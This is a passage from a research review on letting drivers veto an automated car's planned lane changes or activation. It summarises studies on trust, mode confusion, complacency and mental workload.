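| How patronising it felt, out of 7 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Comfort, out of 7 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

The veto did not produce the highest usage, and the only reliable difference was between the plain button and the opt-in countdown. Everyone used the automation so much that a default had little room to increase usage. Many participants were curious to see what the car would do, and trying it in a simulator was safe. Hock and colleagues suggest that the plain button did well because it was simple, and that people may have read the opt-in countdown as advice to keep driving by hand, which would fit the idea that people treat a default as a recommendation.

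The groups also didn't differ in trust, either when the experimenter asked after each situation or in the final questionnaire. With six or seven people in each group, only a very large difference would have been easy to detect. Participants did find the veto more persuasive than the other versions. Hock and colleagues also call it more patronising in their abstract, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06).

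Drivers in the veto group let the countdown run out in only 13% of cases, which is about seven times in the whole experiment, since six people each faced nine situations. They usually pressed the button to switch the automation on immediately, so the veto worked much like a permission request. The usage figures therefore provide almost no evidence about what happens when a driver does not respond.

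The incidents say more about this, although there were only three of them:

- One participant was driving at about 100 km/h towards the end of a traffic jam. On hearing that the automation would switch on in ten seconds, the participant thought it was already on, and had to brake hard to avoid a collision.
- Another was trying to change lane on the motorway when the automation took over and steered back to the right-hand lane. In the interview, this driver said it hadn't been a bother.
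- A third was busy working out the traffic at a bend in the city, missed the spoken announcement and didn't look at the screen. The car's takeover came as an annoying surprise, but the participant later said that it didn't matter because the car had coped well.

The driver who thought the automation was already on had experienced mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which state a system is in. This was dangerous because, for a few seconds, neither the driver nor the car was dealing with the traffic ahead. In the motorway incident, both were trying to steer. Hock and colleagues point out that a driver who lets a countdown expire, unlike one who presses a button, has taken no deliberate step to change modes. They conclude that designers would have to eliminate mode confusion completely before putting such a feature in a production car.

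A veto over a lane change carries less of this risk because the car is driving both before and after the countdown. A driver could still misunderstand the countdown, for example by thinking they had cancelled the manoeuvre when they hadn't. They would then be unprepared when the car began to change lanes.

The interviews also show that drivers let the countdown expire for different reasons, which can't be told apart from the car's data alone. One participant let the automation switch on "because I had to concentrate on the road", which made it the more comfortable option. The driver at the bend hadn't noticed that there was anything to refuse. Half of the veto group said something positive about automatic activation, including "I did not need to decide what to do".

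The extra button for switching on at once makes a driver's silence a little easier to interpret. If most willing drivers press it, a countdown that runs out is more likely to mean that the driver is busy, uncertain or unaware. A designer could then make the car more cautious when nobody responds, but the car would no longer be treating silence as a simple yes.

### Other experiments close to a veto

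Very few driving studies have tested a true veto window. The Tsukuba and Ulm experiments gave a timed veto to 46 people in total, 40 of whom used it for a single lane change. No other experiment with a timed veto over a manoeuvre seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026.

*Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior* (Woide, Colley and colleagues, 2022) is the closest study to this situation. In a simulator, an automated car overtook slower vehicles on a foggy country road. Participants could see only 50 metres ahead, but the car had a simulated radar that worked through the fog. The display announced each overtaking manoeuvre when the car was 175 metres behind the slower vehicle, and the car overtook unless the participant held down the brake until a sound played. If the participant cancelled, the car went back to following. There was no countdown or stated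 deadline, so this was partly a veto and partly an override.

The 28 participants each experienced four overtaking manoeuvres. Half of them had a display with a bird's-eye view of the road ahead and other traffic. Half of the participants also met oncoming cars. Those with the display could check it against these cars, which appeared on the screen and then emerged from the fog at the expected moment. Participants who had both the display and the oncoming cars rejected 18% of the manoeuvres, while the other three groups rejected an average of 68%.

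When there was no oncoming traffic to confirm that the display worked, people who had it trusted the car less than those who did not. Woide and colleagues think that these participants had no reason to believe the car could detect oncoming vehicles. Each group had only seven people, and the researchers had asked them to intervene whenever they felt uncomfortable or unsafe, which must have encouraged rejections. Even so, the gap between 18% and 68% is large, and it suggests that drivers' use of a veto depends heavily on whether they have been able to check what the car detects, as the Tsukuba drivers could by looking in the mirror.

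Other recent studies are related but did not test a timed veto. *Find My Friend* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2024) compared a car that asked for approval before driving to a new destination with one that went there without asking. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) studied when expert participants overrode a car that was passing a parked vehicle in a simulation of city streets.

A little evidence also comes from real roads, but it concerns permission requests. In interviews for *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), one Tesla driver described gaining confidence in automatic lane changes after an update required the driver to confirm each one: "I let it tell me when to change lanes and I just confirmed it." The driver had distrusted the car because it often got into the wrong lane. The lane changes on that trip were also smooth, so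 the driver may have gained trust because the car drove better, because it asked first, or both.

Some researchers are now moving from buttons to conversation. *ELI* (2026) presents an interface based on a large language model and criticises earlier approval systems for limiting drivers to predefined responses. Conversation might have suited the nine drivers in Tsukuba who cancelled the car's lane change and then made their own. If they wanted a different gap, they could have told the car to wait instead of cancelling.

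## Why might a veto raise or lower trust?

A veto might raise trust because it tells drivers what the car is about to do, gives them a say in it, and lets them correct a machine they know is imperfect. It might lower trust if the car seems unsure or the countdown makes drivers anxious. Almost none of the evidence comes from studies of veto windows. Most of it concerns overrides, written descriptions of cars, or forecasting tasks that don't involve cars.

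### Knowing what the car will do

Uncertainty reduction theory, the basis of Du and colleagues' predictions, also holds that the more uncertain people are about someone, the less they trust them. Research Live's *Put your trust in an automated car* gives the example of a car that stops at an empty crossing, waits five seconds and drives off. The passenger has no idea what just happened, but the stop would make sense if they knew that the car always stops when anyone is near the crossing or the pavement.

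A veto window consists of an announcement and a button, and the theory mainly supports the announcement. An experiment by Verberne, Ham and Midden, in *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*, gives some idea of how much information affects trust. They asked 61 people to read descriptions of three adaptive cruise control systems, which adjust a car's speed. One only advised the driver when and how hard to brake or accelerate, another braked and accelerated itself and gave the driver the same information, and the third acted without giving any information. Average trust was 4.78 out of 7 for the system that only advised, 4.10 for the one that acted and informed, and 3.65 for the one that acted silently. All three differences were reliable, and they matched the results of an earlier experiment by the same researchers.

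Information raised trust by about half a point when the system acted for the driver, but having the system act lowered trust by slightly more than that. This fits the idea that people trust a car more when they keep control. But a system that only advises also requires less trust, because a driver can ignore bad advice but not braking that has already happened. None of the three systems offered a veto, and nobody drove with any of them.

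The experiment also varied the systems' goals. Participants ranked comfort, energy efficiency and speed, then read about systems with either the same ranking or the reverse. Trust averaged 4.40 for systems that shared the participant's goals and 3.95 for those that didn't, although the difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. A veto could help when goals differ, since a driver who cares about comfort could refuse lane changes that only save time. But it wouldn't change the car's goals, and repeated announcements of unwanted lane changes would keep reminding the driver of the mismatch.

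More information can lower trust. *Information vs situation* (2025) describes an experiment by Ha and colleagues (2020) in which, when people thought the situation was risky, the most detailed explanations produced the lowest trust and no explanation produced the highest. The order reversed in situations that seemed safe. Perhaps explaining a danger in detail mostly draws attention to it. A veto announcement for a lane change into fast traffic could have the same effect.

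### Feeling in control

Sense of agency, the feeling of starting and controlling an action, tends to weaken as automation increases. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that drivers who lose it may disengage from driving and rely too much on the system.

Having a choice should strengthen a driver's sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on agency, cites an experiment in which people felt the strongest agency when they had the most alternatives and the weakest when they had only one. A veto window gives drivers two alternatives, compared with one under advance notice. But a driver who is happy with the plan does nothing, and doing nothing probably doesn't feel like starting an action. If so, a permission request should give a stronger sense of agency than a veto, because the driver has to press something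 to make the car move over. No experiment seems to have compared the two.

Being able to step in might raise drivers' trust even if they never do it. Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2022) state in *EMMI*, a plan for a German research project, that people trust automation more when they can overrule it. They did not test this themselves, and cite a 2016 paper by Schaefer and Straub on removing the steering wheel and pedals from driverless vehicles. In the Tesla interviews in *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception*, some drivers still trusted the car even though its braking did not match what they wanted. The paper attributes this partly to how easily they could take over and partly to their good experiences with the system.

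A veto button may add little reassurance for a Level 2 or Level 3 driver, who already has a wheel and pedals. It could matter more in a Level 4 car without these controls, where the button might be the passenger's only way to influence the car.

Feeling in control is also different from being ready to act. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people overtook slower traffic on a simulated country road in a car that did part of the steering. On every automated drive, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards them without warning, so the driver had to steer away. Drivers could override the car at any moment, but it announced nothing and offered no veto.

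Slower reactions were associated with higher ratings of control (p = .014), although the researchers had expected the opposite. Drivers who felt in control may have seen no need to hurry. The result could also be due to chance, since it was one of 15 relationships the researchers tested between ratings and behaviour. If it holds up, a driver's report of feeling in control is a poor guide to whether they would press a veto button in time. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, taking over more often was not associated with feeling more responsible.

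### Accepting a machine that makes mistakes

The best-known evidence that control makes people accept imperfect automation comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). In an earlier paper, the same researchers had found that most people would use a forecasting formula until they saw it make mistakes. Many then preferred human forecasts, even when they knew the formula was more accurate. They called this algorithm aversion, and the 2016 paper tested whether letting people correct the formula would overcome it.

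Participants predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, from 0 to 100, using nine facts about each student. Before starting, they had to choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model that used the same facts. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 points on average, and they earned a bonus for accuracy. Different groups could change the model's forecasts by different amounts.

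| Experiment | What people could change if they chose the model | Share who chose the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University laboratory | Nothing | 32% |
| University laboratory | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| University laboratory | Every forecast, by up to 10 points | 76% |
| Online | Nothing | 47% |
| Online | Every forecast, by up to 10 points | 71% |
| Online | Every forecast, by up to 5 points | 71% |
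| Online | Every forecast, by up to 2 points | 68% |

The laboratory experiment had 288 participants, including a fourth group who saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked, and the online experiment had 816. Being able to adjust the forecasts mattered a great deal, however small the permitted adjustment. Two points can barely correct a model that is off by 17.5, and people allowed two points changed the forecasts by only 1.33 on average.

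In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. People who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied and more willing to give up control afterwards. 30% of them chose to use the model with no adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had had to use its forecasts unchanged. However, the people who couldn't adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't found out how bad their own judgement was.

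Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* presents this work as a way that might get people to accept self-driving cars. The comparison is reasonable up to a point. The option to overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts is the closest to a veto, because it lets a person reject a whole decision instead of adjusting it. But the forecasters had no countdown, and a bad decision cost them a few dollars at most. They also chose once, in advance, whether to rely on the model, whereas a driver with a veto has to judge each manoeuvre as it arises.

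The forecasters also had no information that the model lacked. A driver may see a motorcycle that the radar has missed, so a driver's corrections could be much more useful than theirs. In the third experiment, people who had to accept the model's first ten forecasts unchanged were more accurate than those who could change them freely. Letting people make changes helped by persuading them to use the model at all. A veto might similarly persuade someone to try automated lane changes instead of driving by hand. For drivers who would have used the feature anyway, a veto improves safety only if they stop the right lane changes.

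The option to adjust forecasts also makes people more willing to use those made by another person. In Dietvorst and colleagues' research, it raised the share who used them from 21% to 41%, similar to the rise from 46% to 69% for a model's forecasts. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and point out that many already rely on it for directions, films and dates. A veto may therefore do little to raise trust among drivers who already trust the car.

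### Why a veto might put drivers off

Participants in Du and colleagues' study thought the car was less intelligent when it asked permission. Announcing an action that the driver can veto sounds more decisive than asking, but the driver can still tell from a cancel button that the designers expect some of the car's decisions to be wrong. If the designers are right, the driver may need to trust the car less. Being open about the car's limits can also protect trust later. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, found that malfunctions and takeover requests temporarily lowered drivers' trust, but not if the drivers had learned about the system's limits beforehand.

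A countdown can also make drivers feel pressured. The only direct evidence comes from the Tsukuba drivers who complained about having six seconds to decide, and nobody measured their anxiety. According to *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), earlier research found that anxiety and discomfort tend to damage trust more than confidence builds it, and that confidence takes longer to have an effect. A few tense countdowns could therefore lower trust overall, even if many others were calm.

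The evidence that a veto feels patronising is weaker still. Drivers in Hock and colleagues' study found the veto somewhat more patronising than the opt-in version, but the difference was not reliable, and the veto applied to switching the automation on. The complaint makes some sense for lane changes too, because the car carries out its plan unless the driver makes the effort to object.

Using a veto may lower a driver's trust more than simply having one available. In George and colleagues' experiment, the more the driver and the car pulled against each other on the steering wheel, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions (p = .001). Pressing a veto button involves no physical struggle, but the driver is still disagreeing with the car. A driver who vetoes every third lane change is unlikely to feel that the car understands their intentions.

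In a trial reported by LAist, passengers rode in the back of a self-driving car with a safety driver in front, and the sight of the steering wheel turning by itself unnerved them. LAist takes this to mean that ordinary controls make passengers anxious and should be removed. But these passengers couldn't reach the wheel, and a working button within reach might have reassured them.

### More trust in the same car

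Liking a car, trusting it and using it often go together, but they didn't always in the experiments. Verberne and colleagues' participants most trusted the system that only gave advice, yet they didn't find it reliably more acceptable than the two that acted. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first two experiments, many more people used the model when they could adjust it, but confidence didn't differ notably between the groups. A veto could likewise persuade more drivers to use automated lane changes without increasing their trust in the car.

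Drivers' behavior can also be hard to interpret as a measure of trust. In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025), 25 people used the same simulated automation, which the experimenters described to some as Level 2 and to others as Level 3. The two groups gave similar answers on trust questionnaires, but the Level 2 group kept their hands higher on the wheel, which the experimenters interpreted as lower trust. But they had told that group to keep their hands on the wheel, so the drivers may just have been following instructions. Counting vetoes as a measure of distrust would have the same problem, because a driver may cancel a lane change simply to take the next exit.

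Higher trust isn't necessarily better calibrated. Suppose a car's planned lane changes are sound 199 times out of 200. Adding a cancel button doesn't improve the radar or the software, so one plan in 200 is still wrong. If drivers trust the car more because of the button, the increase is justified only if they had trusted it too little before, or if they catch some of the bad plans, which requires them to keep checking. A commuter whose car announces ten lane changes a day will go an average of 20 days between bad ones, and every countdown they ignore in between will end safely, which encourages them to stop checking.

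Complacency develops when people stop monitoring a machine closely because it is nearly always right. A veto could make complacency worse if drivers find the button reassuring.

Drivers do trust the automation less, use it less and monitor it more when the danger is obvious. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people drove a simulated Level 3 car while videos played on a tablet. Their trust averaged 5.72 out of 7 on a sunny drive, then fell to 3.77 on a second drive with heavy rain, slight swerves and part of their payment supposedly at stake. The average number of takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and the share of time spent watching videos fell from 42% to 27%. However, everyone took the two drives in the same order, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the rain, the swerves and the money.

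On a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by roughly a third after the first failure. Among drivers who experienced the failures early, it recovered fully before the end of the 15-minute drive. Ebinger and colleagues see the recovery as good calibration, since the car was working properly again. That seems generous to the drivers, because a car that has left its lane twice for no apparent reason is less trustworthy than one that never has, even if its last few minutes were faultless.

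A veto window would not have helped with those swerves, because the car didn't plan them and so could not have announced them. The button can prevent only mistakes in the car's announced plans. Drivers who trust the car more because they can veto its lane changes may also pay less attention to its lane-keeping, which they can't veto.

Early experience can also have a lasting influence on behaviour. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 42 students ten videos of an automated car. One group saw it succeed every time, and the other saw it fail every time. Both groups then watched 20 more videos, in which it succeeded between 70% and 95% of the time. Partway through each video, the students said whether they would take over. Both groups' stated trust soon followed the car's actual accuracy,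 but the group that had first seen only successes still agreed with the car more often when deciding whether to take over.

A driver could therefore admit that the car has become less reliable and still let the countdown run. But Ayoub and colleagues' measure of agreement counted how often a student's choice matched how the car then performed. Since the car usually succeeded, students who rarely took over would usually be right and score highly, so the measure can't distinguish complacency from good judgement.

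### Drivers who want more say, or less

A veto may raise some drivers' trust and lower others', and an average across drivers can hide the difference. Avgousti found that people who were more comfortable with automation before the experiment trusted the simulated car more and pressed its control buttons less. The subgroups in the Tsukuba experiment were too small to show whether reactions to a veto differ in the same way.

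The drivers who most want a veto won't necessarily use it well. LAist notes that most people think they are good drivers. Someone who overrates their own judgement may badly want a veto and then use it to stop sound manoeuvres, while a skilled driver might seldom need one but notice a closing gap immediately. Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment shows that misplaced confidence can reduce accuracy. People who chose to rely on their own forecasts in the second round were off by 24.5 points on average, compared with 18.2 for those who simply used the model. No experiment seems to have compared how drivers use a veto with how well they drive.

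An adjustable setting could let drivers choose a permission request, a veto window or advance notice. People's preferences do seem to differ enough to justify one. In a design workshop for *Information vs situation*, some participants wanted the car to communicate only in an emergency, while others wanted to see everything it was processing and how it chose its actions. The online study that followed found that more information increased trust and comfort on average, though it may not have suited everyone.

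A single setting would still not suit every situation. *Information vs situation* also reports that how much automation people accepted depended partly on the driving environment and on what was happening in the scene. Drivers may want a veto over leaving the motorway but only a notification of a routine lane change. Their wishes may also change with experience. CCS Insight's *Trust Me, I'm a Car* describes passengers who liked a self-driving car's spoken messages at first but wanted it to talk less once they were comfortable.

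More settings also create more ways to get confused. If the car treats no response as approval for lane changes but as refusal for exits, or if someone else changed the settings the day before, a driver may not know what will happen when they do nothing. People may also choose a setting they like over the one they need. A driver who switches off the countdown because the car has always been right is doing what a complacent driver would do. That may be acceptable for a Level 4 passenger, whose safety shouldn't depend on the veto button, but a Level 2 driver still has to check every lane change, whatever the setting.

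## Does a veto add to mental workload?

Nobody seems to have measured mental workload while drivers used a timed veto over a manoeuvre. The Tsukuba researchers didn't ask about workload, and Du and colleagues, who found no reliable rise in it, tested a permission request rather than a veto. Any answer has to draw on the steps that a veto requires and on experiments with other arrangements. It also depends on what the person would be doing without the veto. A veto almost certainly gives a passenger with a book more to do, but it may add only a little for a driver who is already watching the road.

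### Seven steps in six seconds

Take the Level 3 driver who is halfway through an email when the car announces a lane change in six seconds. To use the veto well, this driver has to:

1. Notice the chime and recognise what it means.
2. Stop writing.
3. Look up and find the slow traffic, the free lane and anything coming up from behind.
4. Judge whether the car's plan is sound.
5. Decide before the countdown ends.
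6. Press the button, or deliberately leave it alone.
7. Go back to the email and remember how the sentence was going to end.

Only the sixth step differs between a driver who agrees with the plan and one who vetoes it, so counting button presses would badly underestimate the work. The six-second countdown measures how long the car waits and leaves out the seventh step, but the driver keeps losing time until they are fully back to work on the email.

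A conscientious driver with a veto has to check whenever the car prompts them, whereas a busy driver can put off checking if the car has to request permission.

A veto may take up some attention even when the car isn't announcing anything. A driver who knows that silence counts as consent has a reason to keep the music low, glance up now and then, and avoid any task that is hard to put down. The effort probably varies a lot with trust, since drivers who trust the car completely may not bother with these precautions, while others may hardly relax at all.

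### Bainbridge's ironies and the short prompt

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about operators in industrial plants, makes the best-known argument that automation can leave people with harder work. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. The operator also loses the practice and up-to-date knowledge needed to check it.

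Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This doesn't count against a six-second prompt. Bainbridge concluded that monitoring should be left to an automatic alarm with a sound, and a veto prompt is similar because it signals when the driver should look. But an alarm is supposed to sound when something is wrong, whereas a veto chime accompanies every planned lane change, so the driver still has to pick out the rare bad plan from many good ones.

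Bainbridge's point about what operators keep in their heads is more worrying for a veto. Plant operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Those who had to act quickly without this preparation could use only minimal information. A lane change is much simpler than running a chemical plant, but the driver writing an email has the same problem on a smaller scale. A glance at the mirror shows where a motorcycle is, but judging how fast it is closing takes a longer look. A driver who gets only a short prompt is worse off than one who watches continuously, because the prompt leaves so little time to catch up.

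Checking can also duplicate work. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath (1980) in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. Similarly, a driver who decides independently whether to overtake and then compares that decision with the car's plan has more to do than one who only checks whether the plan looks acceptable. Bainbridge describes the study in a single sentence and cites a talk, so it is weak evidence for a claim about cars.

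Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for rare events over a long period. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed studies of task performance, self-reported workload, stress and blood flow in the brain, and concluded that long periods of monitoring are demanding even though the person appears to be doing very little. This matters mainly for the comparison, because a Level 2 driver who supervises properly is already working hard before the first chime. The review doesn't show that a six-second check is exhausting.

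Researchers disagree about why people get worse at monitoring over time. In *Psychophysiological investigation of vigilance decrement*, Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) set out two explanations: the task provides too little stimulation and attention drifts, or sustained effort wears down the capacity to concentrate. Warm and colleagues favour the second, and Helton and Russell (2015) describe attempts to combine the two. If boredom is the main problem, an occasional decision about a lane change might help a driver stay alert. If the main problem is exhaustion, the decision adds another demand on a tired driver, unless it comes with a rest from watching.

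### Ten prompts an hour

A veto prompt might reduce a driver's workload. It shows the driver when to look and what to look for, it breaks up a dull journey, and responding to it now and then should be easier than watching the road continuously. Whether the driver gets these benefits depends on what the veto replaces.

Ten six-second prompts during a one-hour journey take up one minute, or less than 2% of the time. A Level 4 passenger reading a contract would also be interrupted every six minutes on average. If the passenger needs another 20 seconds each time to find the right clause and pick up the argument, the total loss is four minutes and 20 seconds. The passenger may also give up on the contract and look at photographs instead, which would not show up in a count of lost seconds. With advance notice, the same passenger could safely ignore all ten announcements.

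A Level 2 driver should be watching the road for the whole hour anyway, so the ten prompts take up time already meant for that task. Judging the car's plans is extra work, though some of it may replace the work of guessing what the car will do next. The driver still has to watch the road between prompts. One who looks up only when the chime sounds would have an easier journey but would miss everything the car doesn't announce, including its steering errors.

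A Level 3 driver must already stay somewhat ready to act, and a veto adds more occasions to do so. At any level of automation, using a veto looks easier than driving manually, because a manual driver makes the same ten decisions and also steers.

The effect of a veto on workload also depends on what else the driver is doing. *Physiological indicators of driver workload during car-following scenarios and takeovers* reports that workload was higher when drivers did a side task during automated driving than when they monitored the automation or followed a car manually. A prompt may therefore arrive when the driver's workload is already at its highest. A driver who drops the side task completely could even have less to do for those six seconds, but one who tries to finish typing a word while checking the mirror has more. The same paper reports that workload during takeovers was higher when the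 car ahead was closer. The automated lane changes in Tsukuba left very short gaps, so a driver who allowed one and then regretted it might have to take over in demanding conditions.

### Lane changes during a quiz

Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021) came closest to measuring how much interruptions disrupt drivers, in *Keeping the driver in the loop through semi-automated or manual lane changes*. They analysed data from 85 BMW employees who drove a moving simulator of a Level 3 car. Each person took three rides of about 12.5 minutes, in random order, and could answer trivia questions on a tablet while riding. Each ride called for four lane changes, three to overtake a slower vehicle and one at a motorway interchange.

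A sound and a text message marked each situation in all three versions, none of which involved a veto. In the automated version, the message said the car was changing lane, and the driver had nothing to do. In the semi-automated version, the driver put both hands on the wheel and used the indicator to start the lane change, then had to supervise at Level 2 until the manoeuvre was over. In the manual version, the driver switched the automation off and drove.

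| Average result | Automated | Semi-automated | Manual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiz questions answered per ride | 70 | 53 | 54 |
| Time looking at the quiz between lane changes | 61.9% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| Time looking at the road and mirrors between lane changes | 10.5% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Satisfaction, from −2 to 2 | 1.26 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Usefulness, from −2 to 2 | 1.38 | 0.81 | 0.40 |

Drivers who had to take part in the semi-automated version answered 17 fewer questions, a drop of about a quarter. At the pace of the automated ride, those questions would have taken about three minutes, or 45 seconds for each of the four situations. These drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road until they had overtaken and moved back, so a veto should take far less time.

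The gaze figures come from the stretches between lane changes, when the car was driving itself in every version. Drivers still spent six percentage points less of that time looking at the quiz if they had to start the lane changes themselves. Dillmann and colleagues recorded about 7.4 minutes of these stretches per ride, so the difference is nearly half a minute. This is consistent with staying ready taking mental effort, although drivers may also have been slow to return to the quiz after each manoeuvre.

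Dillmann and colleagues treat the change as a benefit, with some justification. Each ride ended with a vehicle ahead braking hard, which forced the driver to take over. Drivers who braked reached maximum deceleration 13.5% sooner after rides with semi-automated lane changes, and 17% sooner after rides with manual ones, than after the automated ride. Drivers who steered also did so more smoothly after the semi-automated and manual rides. For a Level 3 driver, a better takeover could be worth some lost quiz answers. A Level 4 passenger would lose the answers without gaining anything, since the car handles its own emergencies.

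Not every result favoured involvement, as drivers were slowest to start braking after the semi-automated ride. They took 1.94 seconds, compared with 1.81 seconds after the automated ride and 1.66 seconds after the manual one. Dillmann and colleagues suspect that drivers were unsure how the semi-automated system would react in an emergency. A veto could cause similar doubts if drivers don't know what the car will do after they cancel a lane change.

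It's also unclear whether a veto would bring the benefits. Drivers in the other two versions practised using the car's controls, while someone with a veto at most presses a button. A driver who ignored the countdowns would probably do as well in the quiz as in the automated version. One who checked the road at each countdown would miss some answers, but nobody has measured how many.

The experiment had no workload questionnaire. The satisfaction scores suggest that people liked having less to do, but a driver can dislike a task because it is pointless rather than hard. In addition, all the participants worked for the company that built the system.

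### Choosing manoeuvres without driving

Under manoeuvre control, the driver chooses manoeuvres and the car carries them out. Siebert, Radtke and colleagues tested this with 42 people, mostly young, on a German university campus (*Adjustable Automation and Manoeuvre Control in Automated Driving*, 2019). Participants drove a simulator by hand, rode in it with full automation, and used manoeuvre control, starting lane changes and overtaking with a small joystick. After each version, they rated three statements from 1 to 5.

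| Statement | Manual driving | Manoeuvre control | Full automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I was always in control of the situation." | 3.48 | 2.50 | 1.52 |
| "I felt that I could always intervene in time." | 3.62 | 2.29 | 1.76 |
| "If an accident happens I am responsible." | 3.45 | 3.14 | 2.12 |

None of these statements measures workload, so the study can't show whether choosing manoeuvres was tiring. With the joystick, participants felt much more responsible for an accident than with full automation, but not reliably more able to intervene in time (p = .069). This suggests that a veto might be tiring, because a driver who feels responsible for a lane change without feeling able to prevent a bad one has good reason to keep checking and to worry.

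Even with a workload questionnaire, this experiment would have missed most of what makes a veto demanding, because participants didn't have to evaluate a plan. A recorded voice told them which manoeuvre to start, and any movement of the joystick triggered it, although they didn't know that.

### Low scores and brief peaks

A single workload score for a whole drive can hide a short spike, as it may have done in Du and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a passenger's workload is 10 out of 100 for an hour, except during ten six-second countdowns, when it jumps to 80. The average is only 11.2, and a researcher comparing this journey with one at a steady 10 would almost certainly find no difference. People don't fill in questionnaires by averaging, and one frightening countdown might dominate their memory of the drive. But the final score alone doesn't show whether the drive had a few hard moments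 or was slightly tiring throughout.

*Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load* (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2019) shows how much a questionnaire and a more direct measure of workload can differ. Sixteen people drove a Tesla on Dutch motorways, with and without its Level 2 automation. Half owned a Tesla and knew the system, and half had never used driving automation. After each drive, they completed the NASA-TLX questionnaire without its weighting step. During part of each drive, they also did a detection-response task, in which they pressed a button attached to one finger whenever they heard a tone. Slower responses suggest that driving or supervising the automation leaves less spare attention.

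| Drivers and traffic | Rated workload, manual | Rated workload, automated | Response time, manual | Response time, automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla owners, busy motorway | 48% | 24% | 491 ms | 548 ms |
| Tesla owners, quiet motorway | 32% | 10% | 386 ms | 379 ms |
| Newcomers, busy motorway | 43% | 43% | 460 ms | 532 ms |
| Newcomers, quiet motorway | 30% | 25% | 420 ms | 451 ms |

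On the busy motorway, the owners rated their workload half as high with the automation on, yet they responded to the tones more slowly. Stapel and colleagues conclude that drivers underestimate how much attention supervision takes. The owners came from a Tesla forum, so their ratings may also reflect general satisfaction with the car. Each group had only six to eight people, which makes the comparison between owners and newcomers uncertain. Across all the drivers, however, the automation slowed responses by a reliable 38 ms.

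The table leaves out the tones that sounded during lane changes, which Stapel and colleagues identified from video and analysed separately. On the busy motorway, lane changes slowed the owners' responses by 240 ms and the newcomers' by 261 ms. A standard memory task, in which people must keep recalling the previous item, slows responses during ordinary driving by about as much. Owners missed 12% of the tones during lane changes and newcomers missed 19%, compared with no more than about 4% in any condition in the table.

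These peaks show that workload can rise sharply for a few seconds in a drive that the same people rate as fairly easy, and a veto prompt would come just before one of those moments. They don't measure how much workload a veto adds, because the drivers chose when to change lane and, at Level 2, had to supervise the manoeuvre.

### Measuring a six-second event

Other instruments are also poorly suited to measuring workload over such a short time. Stapel and colleagues calculated heart-rate variability, which tends to fall when people make a mental effort, over five-minute periods. A six-second countdown would make up 2% of each period. They found no effect of automation or traffic on any heart measure, and suspect that talking and gripping the wheel masked any effect.

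A detection-response task measures workload on a finer time scale, but the tones come three to five seconds apart, so a six-second countdown contains only one or two. Ten countdowns would yield about 15 responses per person. Researchers would have to mark when each prompt occurred and pool the responses across many drivers. If the prompt is a chime, they should replace the tones with a vibration, because drivers could confuse the two sounds. The task may also add to the workload. Drivers in the Tesla rated their mental demand at 36.9% with the tones and 32.4% without them.

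Eye tracking can follow a driver's gaze through a single countdown, from the email to the road, the mirror and the button, but it can't show whether the driver understood what was there. Bainbridge describes a similar problem with making operators keep a written log to hold their attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Longer looks at the road are also an ambiguous measure of workload, because the driver may be finding the decision difficult or just being careful. The equipment can also fail, and Stapel and colleagues obtained complete eye recordings from only two of their 16 drivers.

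A good test of a veto would therefore combine a questionnaire for the whole drive, a quick rating straight after some of the prompts, and eye tracking and a response task during the countdowns. It would also record how long people took to resume what they had been doing.

### Is supervision easy to begin with?

A prompt can usefully fill a supervising driver's idle time only if supervision leaves the driver with spare attention. The most extensive recent evidence doesn't show that it generally does. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants in total and found no overall difference in workload between Level 2 and manual driving. The estimated difference was 0.04 standard deviations, where 0.2 would count as small.

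The result varied with the measure. Questionnaire ratings of workload were 0.23 standard deviations lower with automation, but this difference was not reliable. Physiological measures showed no difference. Behavioural measures, nearly all of them response times, showed slightly higher workload with automation, by 0.13 standard deviations (p = .019). Vasta and Biondi are cautious about this last result because only two of the eight studies behind it had found a significant effect, and because drivers can also respond slowly when they have too little to do and stop paying attention.

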